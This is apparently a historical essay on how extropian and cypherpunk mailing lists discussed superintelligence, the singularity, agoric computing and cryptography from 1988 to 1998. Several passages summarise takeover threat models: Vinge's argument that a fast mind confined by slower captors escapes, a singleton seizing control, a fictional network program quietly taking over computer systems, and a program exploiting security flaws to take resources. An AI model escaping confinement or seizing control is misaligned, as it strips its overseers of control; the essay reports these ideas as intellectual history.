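# AI risk and superintelligence in extropian, cypherpunk and cryptocurrency communities

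## Extropians, cypherpunks and the ideas they shared

The extropians and the cypherpunks were overlapping communities of technologists, most of them libertarian, that formed between 1988 and 1992. The extropians wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. The cypherpunks wanted to defend privacy and liberty by writing cryptographic software and giving it away. Both groups did most of their arguing on electronic mailing lists. Some members later designed forerunners of Bitcoin, and others helped found the field now called AI safety.

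Many extropians and cypherpunks expected machines far more intelligent than humans, and nearly all distrusted central control. These beliefs were hard to reconcile, and over the next three decades the conflict between them kept raising the question of whether power should be spread out or placed in safe hands if one machine could outthink everyone.

### The Extropy Institute and its principles

Max More, a philosopher who grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, and Tom W. Bell, later a law professor, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the title was a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. The Extropians mailing list followed in 1991. The Extropy Institute began in 1992 according to Bostrom, but in 1990 according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. The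 movement was small. Its magazine had several thousand subscribers, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's critical essay *The Extropian Creed*. In *Extropy Institute information* (1997), More advertised articles in the magazine on anti-ageing drugs, nanotechnology, machine intelligence, encryption, electronic money and how to abolish the income tax.

Extropians shared a short creed. The 1996 version of More's *The Extropian Principles* lists five commitments: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The first four describe transhumanism, the view that people should use science to move beyond their biological limits. The fifth is political. More rejected "the technocratic idea of central control by self-proclaimed experts" and looked forward to power shared among many independent agents, with markets coordinating their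 plans. He wrote little about danger. A single sentence both favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and rejects any stifling of progress. He expected humans to merge with their machines eventually.

Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, at first thought that an extropian had to be a libertarian. Bostrom's message to the list in October 1997 defined extropianism as transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets should replace the state altogether. More objected, and Bostrom retracted the point. More's reply of November 1997 described a possible extropian who values spontaneous order but is not a libertarian, and who wants taxes to pay for school vouchers and governments to act together on global warming. More also kept revising the political principle, whose wording softened over the years but remained hostile to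 concentrated power. In August 1996 More planned to replace "Spontaneous Order" with "Self-Ownership". By November 1997 the Extropy Institute's *New Mission Statement and Information* listed both, and Bostrom's history records a later change to "open society".

### The Cypherpunks list

The cypherpunks' politics began with public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976. Ordinary encryption uses the same secret key to lock and unlock a message, so two people must meet, or trust a courier, before they can write in private. Public-key cryptography removes that step by giving each user a linked pair of keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The holder can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.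 In RSA, the best-known system of the period, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes quickly, but in the 1990s nobody knew a practical way to recover them from the product. Signatures mattered to the cypherpunks as much as secrecy did, because someone who signs everything with one key can build a reputation, make agreements and spend digital money under a pseudonym without having to reveal their real name to any official.

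Timothy May, a retired Intel physicist, forecast "crypto anarchy" in the *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* of 1988, in which untraceable communication and payment would put much of life beyond the reach of states. According to May (1999), he and the mathematician Eric Hughes called the first cypherpunk meetings in 1992, Hugh Daniel arranged the mailing list, and John Gilmore hosted it on his own machine. The list grew quickly, and cryptoanarchy.wiki's *What is the Cypherpunks Mailing List?* reports an estimated 2,000 subscribers in 1997 and about 30 messages a day from late 1996 to early 1999. Its subjects ranged from mathematics to the politics of anonymity and reputation, according to dusan's *Cypherpunks mailing list archive (1992-1998)* (2011). Not everyone shared May's views; in 1993 he guessed that half the list was strongly libertarian or anarchist and a fifth was liberal or left-wing.

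### Who belonged to both

Eight names recur in the history that follows.

| Person | Known for |
|---|---|
| Max More | Co-founding the Extropy Institute; writing the Extropian Principles |
| Timothy May | Co-founding the Cypherpunks; the idea of crypto anarchy |
| Hal Finney | Early work on the encryption program PGP; receiving the first Bitcoin payment |
| Nick Szabo | Smart contracts; bit gold, a design for digital money |
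| Wei Dai | b-money, another design for digital money |
| Robin Hanson | Economics of the future; betting markets on disputed questions |
| Nick Bostrom | The concept of a singleton; the book *Superintelligence* (2014) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Friendly AI; co-founding an early AI safety institute |

Finney, Szabo and Dai are the clearest cases of overlap between the two groups. In *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, Giulio Prisco, a subscriber to the extropian list since the 1990s, recalls that all three brought expert cryptography to it. Perry Metzger, whom Prisco calls a staunch extropian libertarian, also posted to the Cypherpunks list and later ran the separate mailing list where Bitcoin's inventor announced the currency. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, wrote to the Cypherpunks list and mostly lurked on the extropian one. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky belong chiefly to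 the extropian side.

Bostrom's history describes the extropian mailing list as a hangout for people who liked futuristic ideas "but who were not necessarily joiners", and counts Finney and Hanson among its more thoughtful regulars. The lists of famous extropians that now circulate, which include Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, show who was around but are poor evidence of what any one of these people believed.

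### Order without a planner

The theory behind this distrust of central control came mostly from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. More (1991) explained it to readers of *Extropy* in *Order Without Orderers*. He distinguished constructed orders, which someone designs, from spontaneous orders, which arise without a designer when many separate elements follow the same rules. Cars and companies' legal structures are constructed orders, while languages, living species and markets are spontaneous ones. In a market, the rules are property rights. More argued that whole societies do best as spontaneous orders with many smaller planned ones inside them, but he did not claim that spontaneous order is always better. An essay, for example, has to be planned.

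Hayek's case against central planning rests on knowledge. In More's version it goes roughly like this:

1. The facts needed to run an economy lie scattered among billions of people, each of whom knows their own circumstances.
2. Some of those people will not tell a planner what they know.
3. Others cannot. Much skill is tacit, and a shopkeeper who handles customers well may be unable to explain how.
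4. Conditions change while officials compile their statistics, so the plan is out of date when it arrives.
5. Even with all the facts in hand, no planner could coordinate them, however powerful the computers.

Prices get around the difficulty. A shortage of tin raises its price, and buyers everywhere use less of it without knowing why it is scarce.

A superintelligence would challenge some steps of this argument more than others. The fifth step is the one a vastly better computer might overturn, because it is a claim about computing power. The middle steps hold up better, because a fast mind still lacks facts that nobody has told it, at least until it can observe people closely enough to infer what they cannot say. More also argued that a constructed order can be no more complex than its designers can comprehend. That limit is severe for human planners, but it loosens as the planner gets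 smarter.

More did not draw that conclusion in 1991, partly because he pictured artificial intelligence itself as a spontaneous order, more like an economy than a dictator. He pointed out in the essay that the brain has no central processor and that neural networks learn by adjusting many small connections. He also took up a proposal by Mark Miller and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for "agoric" computing, in which programs bid against one another for memory and disk space, and suggested coordinating the parts of an artificial mind the same way. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student, made a similar connection on the list in 1996, writing in a message More quoted that spontaneous order had interesting implications for AI as well as for society.

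Hanson's proposal for idea futures also applied the theory to institutions. People would bet on disputed scientific questions, such as when a given technology will arrive, and those with careless opinions would lose money. Policymakers would use the odds as a guide.

The other proposal was private law. After the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, when people were debating what to privatize, *Privately Produced Law* (Bell 1991) argued that law itself should be privatized. In the usual version of the scheme, people buy protection from competing firms, which agree beforehand on arbitrators to settle disputes between their customers. *Polycentric Law*, Bell's introduction to the subject, points to precedents in Anglo-Saxon custom and in the rival legal systems of medieval Europe. It also describes how state law came to dominate its competitors, which is the basis of the standard objection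 to the scheme. Competing law needs competitors of roughly comparable strength, and a superintelligence working for one of them would make it far stronger than the rest.

### The singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer whose novella *True Names* both communities admired, gave them their main account of superintelligence. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, defined the singularity as the change caused when technology creates entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Past that point, Vinge wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The singularity could come about through computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

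More's 1996 principles use the word more loosely, for a time of change so fast that nobody can foresee what lies beyond it, and attribute the expectation only to "some of us". This definition does not require a superhuman machine. Vinge considered a superhuman mind essential, and thought that without one there would only be a glut of riches.

The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task can design a better machine, which can design a better one still. Good thought this would be humanity's last necessary invention, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge doubted the proviso and went through the ways of securing it:

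- **Bans** fail because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage. A government that forbids the work ensures that somebody else gets there first.
- **Confinement** fails because of speed. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of planning for the prisoner takes about half a minute of the captors' time. Sooner or later the prisoner finds a way out, and this prisoner is only a fast human, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". A mind better in kind would be harder still to hold.
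- **Built-in rules** fail by competition again. Rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, and people would come to prefer the unrestricted models.

The argument about confinement assumes a machine whose goals include escaping. The other two arguments assume only rivalry among humans, which extropians admired in markets. Vinge thought human extinction was possible and might not be the worst outcome. He saw no clear way out in amplifying human intelligence instead, since that could create "a rather sinister elite". He thought people still had some freedom to set the starting conditions.

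The amount of freedom depends on what later writers call takeoff speed. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from human level to far beyond it in hours to months, while in a soft takeoff this takes years or decades. Vinge leaned towards a hard takeoff, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. A soft takeoff leaves time for rivals to catch up and for laws and markets to adjust, but after a hard takeoff the first machine to advance that far may have no rivals.

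Bostrom calls the possible outcome a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A world government or a machine could be a singleton, and either could use its power well or badly.

Bostrom had already raised the idea with More in the 1997 exchange about libertarianism. He asked whether someone could be an extropian and still believe that only a worldwide dictatorship was likely to prevent a nanotechnology disaster that would end life on earth. More compared this to asking a peaceable person about killing in a lifeboat. He answered that an extropian who sincerely believed this and put survival first could support a dictatorship for a time while looking for something better, provided it would not permanently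 end extropian hopes. He added that no extropian could do so "under anything remotely like normal assumptions", and he doubted that anyone on the list thought dictatorship would even work. The concession was small, but it changed the question from one of principle to one of probabilities, since the answer now depended on how likely the disaster was and whether the dictatorship would ever give up its emergency power.

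### What the archives hold

The public record of these exchanges is patchy. The extropian list's public archive begins in the summer of 1996, when the list moved to a new server. It holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a March 2026 post introducing a search tool for the archive. The tool also covers the successor list, for a total of 256,000 messages over twenty years. It is unclear how much time separates the two archives. Prisco dates the old one from 1996 to 2003 and the new one from October 2003, but a commenter on the 2026 post reports a gap of about a year and a half between the new archive and the copy of the old one that Wei Dai hosts.

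The most serious loss is the list's first five years of posts. The early list was for paying members, who were not allowed to copy messages to outsiders. One subscriber wrote in August 1996 that it had always been private. When Yudkowsky (1999) heard that nobody had kept the early posts, he replied largely in capitals and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Max More answered that practically everything since 1991 or 1992 was safe in a private copy, and that at least a couple of other people had it too. Those posts have not become public. In 2006 Finney, quoted by Prisco, blamed a policy of "quasi-secrecy" and feared that much of the discussion was gone.

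The Cypherpunks were open from the start, and their early record is better. The *Cypherpunks Mailing List Archive* on cryptoanarchy.wiki runs from 1992 to early 1999, though some dates are wrong and some replies are separated from their threads. It has nothing from 2000 to 2013, when the list ran first on several machines at once and then, for its last eight years, on only one.

A dated message is good evidence that someone had made an argument by that date. It is weaker evidence of what other subscribers thought, because a few people wrote a great deal and most wrote little or nothing. An early date also doesn't establish influence. The forum post *a double feature on the extropians* expresses surprise at how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk the list had covered by 1996, but an idea can appear on the list first and still reach later writers another way, or subscribers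 and later writers can both take it from an older book, as they did with Good's idea. The absence of an argument from the surviving messages proves least, because some years are missing.

The archive occasionally shows a later project drawing on the extropians' experience. In a September 1999 post, *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky asked the list how the Extropy Institute and similar bodies had started, who had paid for them and what their charters said, adding that readers could surely guess why he was asking. The following year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

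## What cypherpunks said about machine intelligence, 1988 to 1998

The cypherpunks' founding manifesto treats governments as the opponent and does not mention intelligent machines. AI entered their discussions mainly through Vernor Vinge's fiction and a proposal to run computers as markets. One member, Wei Dai, wrote years later that he first became interested in cryptography because he feared a hostile superintelligence.

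### How crypto anarchy would work

In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), Timothy May forecast that two people would soon be able to exchange messages, do business and negotiate contracts without either learning the other's "True Name, or legal identity". He expected the state to resist, and he granted that many of its concerns would be valid, since people would use the same tools to sell national secrets and stolen goods, and even to arrange assassinations. But he thought none of this would stop the spread of crypto anarchy. He described computers only as equipment, alongside smart cards, satellites and encryption chips.

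May explained the technology in a later essay, *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*. Its first part is the anonymous remailer, a computer that removes the sender's address from an email and passes the message on. The cypherpunks were running about 20 remailers when he wrote the essay, and a user could send a message through several in turn. The sender encrypts the message in layers, one for each remailer. Each remailer can open only its own layer, which contains the next address, so no single operator knows both who wrote the message and who received it.

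Payments need the same protection, because an ordinary bank record would identify both parties. May relied on the cryptographer David Chaum, who had found a way for a bank to sign a digital coin without seeing its serial number. When a shop deposits the coin, the bank can confirm that it is genuine but cannot tell which customer withdrew it.

Cheating was still a problem, because nobody can sue a person they cannot find. May expected reputation to deter it, since the owner of a signing key would lose the reputation attached to that key by swindling a customer. "What matters is persistence, and nonforgeability," he wrote, though he admitted that the economics of such reputations needed a lot more study.

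The combination weakens coercion because a government has to find people before it can tax or punish them. In November 1993 Greg Downing, a reader of the Extropians list, asked what extropians should do about government, and May (1993) replied with *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* and some examples. One example was a register of bad lawyers. American law made it hard for outsiders to keep such a register, but a firm abroad, or one that existed only on the network, could sell the same information to anyone who paid for a query. May thought people who worked for Lockheed or at a supermarket counter would go on paying taxes. But he expected support for taxation to erode as word spread that consultants and writers were sheltering their income, and he thought a tax revolt might follow.

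May also argued that a government could not ban only part of this. If the police could read everything that passed between computers but people still owned private machines, users could encrypt their messages at home and the police would see only unreadable text. An effective ban would therefore have to control what happens inside nearly every computer, including those in other countries. He said this would require prohibiting unapproved encryption, inspecting data on demand, strictly controlling traffic across borders and ending the Internet as people knew it. He doubted that the American government could go that far, even though it already classed encryption software as a munition for export purposes.

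May (1994) developed the politics at much greater length in *The Cyphernomicon*, a huge set of questions and answers that he compiled alone and released to the list that September. He called crypto anarchy an ideology rather than a plan. He thought libertarians were wasting their energy on elections, because the average voter wants to pick the neighbours' pockets, and that new technology would change the facts whichever way people voted. The *Cyphernomicon* names two of his literary models, Vinge's "True Names" and the novelist Ayn Rand, whose heroes hide from the state in a valley called Galt's Gulch behind a screen of mirrors. May thought mathematics would hide people much more easily than mirrors would.

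### What "True Names" supplied

Vinge published "True Names" in 1981. Its heroes are hackers who meet in a shared virtual world under assumed identities and guard their real names above everything, because whoever learns a hacker's true name can have the hacker arrested or killed. Federal agents identify one of them and force him to help hunt the Mailman, who is quietly taking control of the world's computer systems and answers messages only after long delays. The other hackers suspect a foreign power, or even an alien. The Mailman turns out to be a security program that the National Security Agency abandoned years before and left running. It has grown slowly on the network, and it replies late because it cannot yet imitate a person at conversational speed.

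"True Names" contains both of the dangers this history covers, a state that hunts people by name and a machine that nobody knows is there. The cypherpunks took up the first danger. May had read the story in 1986 in a circulating photocopy, and in July 1994 he described telling Vinge "just how important" it had been to May's own ideas about crypto anarchy. When the Bay Area group made "True Names" the theme of a meeting, Hughes (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, gave the topic as pseudonymity in virtual environments. May told the list in January 1995 that Vinge knew about this use of his work and was generally pleased by it.

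The Mailman still posed a problem for May's scheme. May had two tests for a trustworthy pseudonym: its key had to sign consistently, and nobody else could be able to forge it. Neither test required the key's owner to be human. Over time, a program could earn a reputation and hold digital cash just as a person could. Because May accepted pseudonyms whose owners he could not identify, he had given up the one check that would have exposed the machine in Vinge's story.

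### May's doubts about the singularity

May expected an abrupt change that he called the "crypto phase change". Private communication would become so common that the old system of taxes and regulation would give way, much as a liquid suddenly crystallizes around a seed. In the November 1993 posts he wrote that discontinuities happen but infinite spikes do not, and he preferred his term to "Singularity", which he associated with nanotechnology enthusiasts.

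May had a chance to discuss the matter with Vinge the following summer, when both were guests at a party in the hills of Marin County, north of San Francisco. Several people, including Eric Hughes, stayed over until Sunday. In his report to the Cypherpunks list, which Al Billings quoted in a reply, May mentioned "the problems with AI" and the singularity among many other topics, including wormholes, the Extropians and the O. J. Simpson case. Billings asked whether Vinge had said anything of interest to the list. May answered that he had nothing specific to quote because nobody had been taking notes.

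Another subscriber, Benjamin McLemore, asked for Vinge's latest estimate of when the singularity would arrive. He remembered a range of 2013 to 2030, although Vinge's 1993 essay had given 2005 to 2030. May replied that Vinge was "not at all strident" about his dates, and that he himself was more strident in his "deep doubts" that anything like them was reasonable. He gave his grounds in a single parenthesis:

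- progress was slow compared with how much was needed;
- some of the conceptual problems remained unsolved;
- the economic incentives were doubtful, a point he called "all-important" and linked to the difficulty of "crossing the desert".

May did not develop any of these objections, because he had written about them before. The desert is presumably the long period of research between products that sell today and a machine that would repay the whole investment, with too little income in between to keep a company in business. If so, the objection depends on how well the intermediate machines sell, because an AI that gradually becomes more useful would bring in the money to keep improving it. The objection about unsolved concepts is different, since money alone may not solve them.

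May also had a practical objection to McLemore's idea of starting a web page or mailing list to watch for signs of the singularity, such as the human genome project, quantum teleportation and quantum computing. May thought most such reports were marketing hype and that the page would do harm, because clever people already had too many exciting subjects to choose from. He asked why anyone would bother with the necessary work of designing a chip with ten million transistors if the singularity were due on 13 February 2016.

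May sided with Vinge on the mechanism. Both expected the decisive invention to be an artificially intelligent computer that could design a better successor, and neither thought it would need exotic physics. May compared the result to *The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world. He came no closer than that in the message to calling such a machine dangerous. He wrote "Maybe. But only maybe" in response to McLemore's suggestion that the event was perhaps a bit further off than Vinge imagined, maybe 2050.

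The exchange helps explain his priorities. He thought the government was already moving against private encryption, while a machine that could improve itself might be half a century away or more. Someone who believed both would work on cryptography first, whatever they thought a superintelligence would do.

### Computers run as markets

Cypherpunks and extropians also imagined a form of advanced computing in which no single machine takes over. In 1988, the year of May's manifesto, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed agoric computing, named after the *agora*, the Greek marketplace. May borrowed the word in November 1993, when he predicted that online game worlds would become "full-fledged agoric marketplaces". The idea has lasted; the programme of Foresight Institute's *Intcoop Workshop Report 1* (2022) includes a talk by Miller on computational markets and agoric systems.

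On an ordinary computer, the operating system decides which program runs next and how much memory it gets. Like a central planner, it makes these decisions without information about how much the work is worth to the people waiting for it. An agoric system replaces these decisions with trade.

1. The system walls each program off from the others. A program can send another one a request, but cannot read its memory or change its code. This wall does the job of a property right.
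2. Each program has an account of money that other programs can neither forge nor take.
3. Processor time and memory have owners, who charge for them. A program that occupies memory pays rent.
4. Programs earn money by selling services to users and to each other, and they bid for the resources they need.
5. A program that earns more than it spends can buy more time and space. One that cannot pay its rent loses its place.

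Suppose two programs share a processor that auctions its time by the second. The highest bidder gets each second and pays the next-highest bid. The first program plans delivery routes. A customer will pay it 12 cents for a plan that takes 4 seconds to compute, so each second is worth 3 cents to it. The second program sorts photographs and earns 1 cent per second of work. If each bids what a second is worth to it, the route planner wins the first 4 seconds at 1 cent each and keeps 8 of its 12 cents. The photograph sorter then gets the processor to itself. The urgent and valuable job runs first without any part of the system having to compare routes with photographs.

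Suppose somebody writes a better route planner that needs only 3 seconds for the same 12-cent job. Each second is worth 4 cents to the new planner, so it outbids the old one, pays 3 cents a second and keeps 3 cents of the fee. The old planner has to be improved or find other customers. Over many such contests, the collection of programs becomes more capable without anyone designing the improvement centrally.

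Anyone who pictures advanced software this way has little reason to expect one great mind. A program that answers a hard question might buy a translation from one specialist and a calculation from another, so no single program would need to understand the full answer. Good's self-improving machine would then look like an industry in which many firms improve their products and sell them to each other. The industry could still grow very fast, but each participant would depend on suppliers and face competitors, which is the kind of restraint that libertarians trusted most.

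Miller and Drexler argued that a market of programs depends on the rules beneath it. An animal in an ecosystem can get what it needs by eating its neighbour, but a market works only if theft and force are unprofitable. They proposed building the prohibition into the computer itself, so that a program could not steal however much it stood to gain. This is a stronger guarantee than human law offers, provided the security has no flaws. A program that finds a flaw can take what it previously had to buy, and a program much cleverer than the people who built the system is the most likely to find one. The case for a market of machines therefore rests on computer security, which Dai later gave as his reason for taking up cryptography.

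### Wei Dai's reason for writing Crypto++

Dai, who studied computer science at the University of Washington, released Crypto++ in 1995. It is a library of cryptographic routines for use in other software, and Dai believed it was the first general-purpose one with open source code. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Dai (2012) wrote that he started the library shortly after reading Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. A major reason for his interest in cryptography was to increase security against future entities like the novel's villain, the Blight, which SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* calls "a dread AI Power" that wakes after five billion years. He came across the cypherpunks and their concern for privacy and freedom from government later, through studying cryptography. By 2012 he no longer thought that security work was the best protection against such entities.

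Dai was recalling this years later, so his account needs checking against what he wrote in the 1990s. His earliest remark on the subject is in a post to the Cypherpunks list on 6 January 1995, titled *A Fire Upon the Deep* (Dai 1995). The day before, May had recommended Vinge's fiction to a subscriber and mentioned that in Vinge's novel of that name, set in the distant future, people in the know do not really trust public-key cryptography. Dai called this sensible, because the characters cannot know how much computing power their enemies have. He then noted that an "intelligent net packet" takes over an entire planet in the novel, and said this made him "rather nervous about things like Magic Cap". Magic Cap was new software for hand-held devices from General Magic, whose technology included programs that could travel across a network and act for their users.

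So Dai had read the novel and connected it with the safety of real software some months before the version of Crypto++ that he announced that November. But the worry takes up only two sentences of a message that is mostly about how anarchy might work on a galactic scale and whether anonymity would slow an organization down. Neither reply mentioned the intelligent packet. Hughes discussed the cryptography, writing that he had asked Vinge about the line and that Vinge had been thinking of advances in theory, not of enemies with bigger computers. Adam Shostack questioned how much of a burden anonymity would be. Dai answered that sending a message through a chain of n remailers uses at least n times the bandwidth, and that this might hold back May's crypto anarchy if most people would not put up with it.

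Other evidence from these years suggests that Dai had the usual cypherpunk motive. A collection of quotations attributes to Dai (1995) a remark from that February that every government sooner or later tries to reduce its subjects' freedom, so instead of pleading with the current one, "we'll develop the technology" that makes it impossible for governments to succeed. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists the threads he started on the Cypherpunks list from August 1994 onwards. Their titles concern time-stamping, remailers, digital cash, reputation, "idle CPU markets" and new versions of Crypto++, and none mentions AI. Titles are thin evidence, but these don't suggest that AI was his main interest on the list. They also show that he was working on cryptography several months before his first known mention of Vinge's novel. The novel came out in 1992, so Dai could easily have read it before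 he began that work, as he remembers, but the posts don't establish which came first.

The best support for his account is a message he sent to the Extropians list on 24 September 1997. Dai (1997), in *tunneling through the Singularity*, asked how people might pass through a bad singularity unharmed and try again afterwards. An anarchist, for example, might want to escape one "dominated by a single consciousness". People in Vinge's novels escape with a "bobble", a sphere in which time stops and which nothing outside can break. Dai thought bobbles were physically impossible and looked for something real that could protect weak users against an unimaginably strong opponent. Cryptography was the only realistic technology he knew that came close.

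This is because a secret key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so every added bit doubles the attacker's search while adding almost no work for the user. A key of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. A machine that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need about 11 million years to try them all. Dai noted that this holds only if certain unproved assumptions about the difficulty of computation are true, since an opponent who finds a mathematical shortcut has no need to search. If they are true, superior computing power alone helps the attacker very little.

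Dai also recognized that these proofs offer little protection, because they cover only an opponent who reads or alters messages, and a superintelligence could attack the people who send them. He suggested that encrypted computation might hide a mind's thoughts from someone who only watches, but he had no answer to a physical attack. He offered cryptography as evidence that the weak can sometimes hold off the strong with few resources, and he asked the list to study the general problem seriously. He feared, among other outcomes, that the only entity to emerge from the singularity would have the "personality" of the Blight.

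This message is fifteen years older than the recollection and contains the same novel, the same villain and the same hope for cryptography. Dai is therefore very unlikely to have invented the motive after AI risk became widely discussed. But the message was written two years after Crypto++, so it cannot show how much the Blight mattered to him when he began. He could easily have had both motives, because a library that keeps messages from a government is also a first attempt at keeping them from a machine. He did not have to choose between the two until he asked whether encryption could protect anything besides messages.

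Hal Finney took up the problem on 3 October. He proposed loading a small spaceship with supplies and leaving the solar system in a direction that no later intelligence could work out. The direction would serve as a random key, easy to choose but very hard for a pursuer to find by searching the whole sky. The ship would need to travel at a good fraction of the speed of light to get far enough away in time. Finney did not know how easily a pursuer's sensors might detect it, or how the passengers would know when it was safe to come home.

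## The extropian debate on the singularity, 1994 to 1999

In the 1990s, extropians disagreed about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive and whether anyone would control it. Few of them yet shared Dai's fear of a single hostile mind. Robin Hanson expected a crowded labour market, Vinge leaned towards a sudden change, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to cause the change as fast as he could.

### Copied minds and falling wages

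Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, guessed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people will ever attempt. If so, computers would match the brain's raw power before anyone knew how to program them to think, and the quickest way to get a thinking machine would be to copy a person. Engineers would take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every small unit in it, and run a model of the whole on a computer. Hanson called the result an upload and compared making one to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which programmers can do without understanding how the program works.

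The article appeared in *Extropy* in 1994. Hanson thanked Finney, Szabo, More and Vinge for comments on drafts, and May for earlier discussions. Several people who later disagreed about AI had therefore helped with this early treatment of its economics.

Most of the consequences come from copying. A human lawyer takes decades to raise and train, but a copy of a trained one can start work as soon as somebody pays for the hardware. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can borrow the money for its brain and body and repay the loan from its wages.

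Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and a copy of a lawyer costs $10,000 a year in power, upkeep and loan payments. One lawyer would find life worth living with $5,000 a year left after those expenses. This lawyer will keep making copies as long as the wage is above $15,000, and every copy pushes the wage down. The wage for all contract lawyers falls to about $15,000, even if every other lawyer would have refused to work for so little, and most contract lawyers are then copies of this one person.

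Hanson expected this competition to change what uploads valued. Lenders would seek out people willing to work hard for little, and copies that wasted money would lose ground to copies that invested it. Uploads would also come to fear death less, because one that ran out of money and lost its hardware would lose only its experiences since it was last copied. Some would think this hardly worse than having been too drunk to remember a party. On Hanson's assumptions about future hardware, an upload could have a body 7 millimetres tall and live about 260 times faster than a human. Billions of such uploads could fit in one high-rise building.

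Ordinary people's wages would also fall, but total wealth would rise. Those who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer, while people who had only their labour to sell would lose. Hanson advised readers to spread their investments. If voters forced politicians to act, he wanted the politicians to tax uploads and compensate the losers, because a ban would only move the work to another country. He admitted in a footnote that, if each copy were counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

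He also opposed delaying uploading, arguing that a longer wait would make the change more sudden and unequal. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held uploading up, so the first few people to upload could make more copies of themselves and run them faster. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then take nearly every job.

Nobody rules in this scenario. Hanson asked why short people do not rise up and kill all the tall ones, and answered that they live among tall people, have tall friends, and cannot be sure who would be next. He therefore wanted uploads to live, trade and borrow under the same institutions as everyone else, and he thought similar reasoning applied to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

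Comparing copies to short people is weak, because short people have little in common except height, while a million copies of one lawyer share most of their memories and values. Hanson himself expected some families of copies to be very loyal, and thought some might put their decisions about further copying under central control. The economy he described had no ruler, but copies of so few people did most of the work that they could come to rule it.

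His starting guess has turned out wrong. By December 2026 AI systems were doing many kinds of skilled work, and nobody had uploaded a human. The argument about wages still holds, because it depends only on workers being cheap to copy. The argument about keeping the peace is harder to apply to AI systems, since it assumes workers who start out as humans with human attachments.

### Dated forecasts

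In 1995 *Extropy* published the feature "Future Forecasts". Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists seven contributors: Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, Eric Drexler, FM-2030, Mark Miller, Max More and Nick Szabo. They estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be eating asteroids, according to *a double feature on the extropians*. Neither had happened by December 2026.

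The futurist FM-2030, born Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, took his name from a forecast that humanity would conquer death around his hundredth birthday, in 2030, according to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*. He died in 2000. Max More became warier about dates. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson, 1998) quotes a message in which More complained that a journalist had misrepresented him. He explained that he had declined to predict a breakthrough in life extension because nobody could time the discoveries it depended on.

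Forecasts about hardware were more accurate. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote for *Extropy*, predicted in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) that within fifty years a personal computer could match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in raw power. Hanson assumed that a brain needs about 10¹⁵ instructions per second, though nobody knows whether that figure is right. The fastest supercomputer reached roughly that speed in 2008, and by the mid-2020s a single AI chip could do so, at least in low-precision arithmetic.

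In October 1997 Yudkowsky derived a date for the singularity from the way forecasts of it had changed. He told the list that people in 1980 had expected it in 2035, while people in 1995 expected it in 2020. The expected date was moving a year earlier with each year that passed, so it would meet the current date in about 2008. He called this his "oddest calculating method yet" and found it strangely compelling. Finney replied that the singularity seemed to stay 20 to 30 years away, and asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had expected it in 2035.

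Finney had found the weak point, since the whole calculation rested on two forecasts. A later message in the thread quoted some older forecasts. In a story published in 1966, Vinge had dated the enhancement of intelligence to 1984. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had expected a $10 million machine to have enough computing power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 machine to have it by 2030. These dates do not show the singularity getting steadily closer, and 2008 passed without one. The period Vinge forecast in 1993 runs to 2030 and has not yet ended.

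### The September 1998 discussion

In September 1998 Hanson asked the list to focus on Vinge's version of the singularity, because everyone had a different one and no version got enough criticism.

Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, addressed Vinge's claim that people could not foresee what lay beyond the singularity. Extropians often compared humans facing a superintelligence to insects facing humans. Finney pointed out that insects don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans proves little. Their behaviour still works as a rough model of their surroundings. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice and cockroaches do well around humans. At the level of detail that matters to an insect, its model of humans is fairly successful. People might likewise predict some simple things about a superintelligence, even if most of its thoughts remained beyond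 them.

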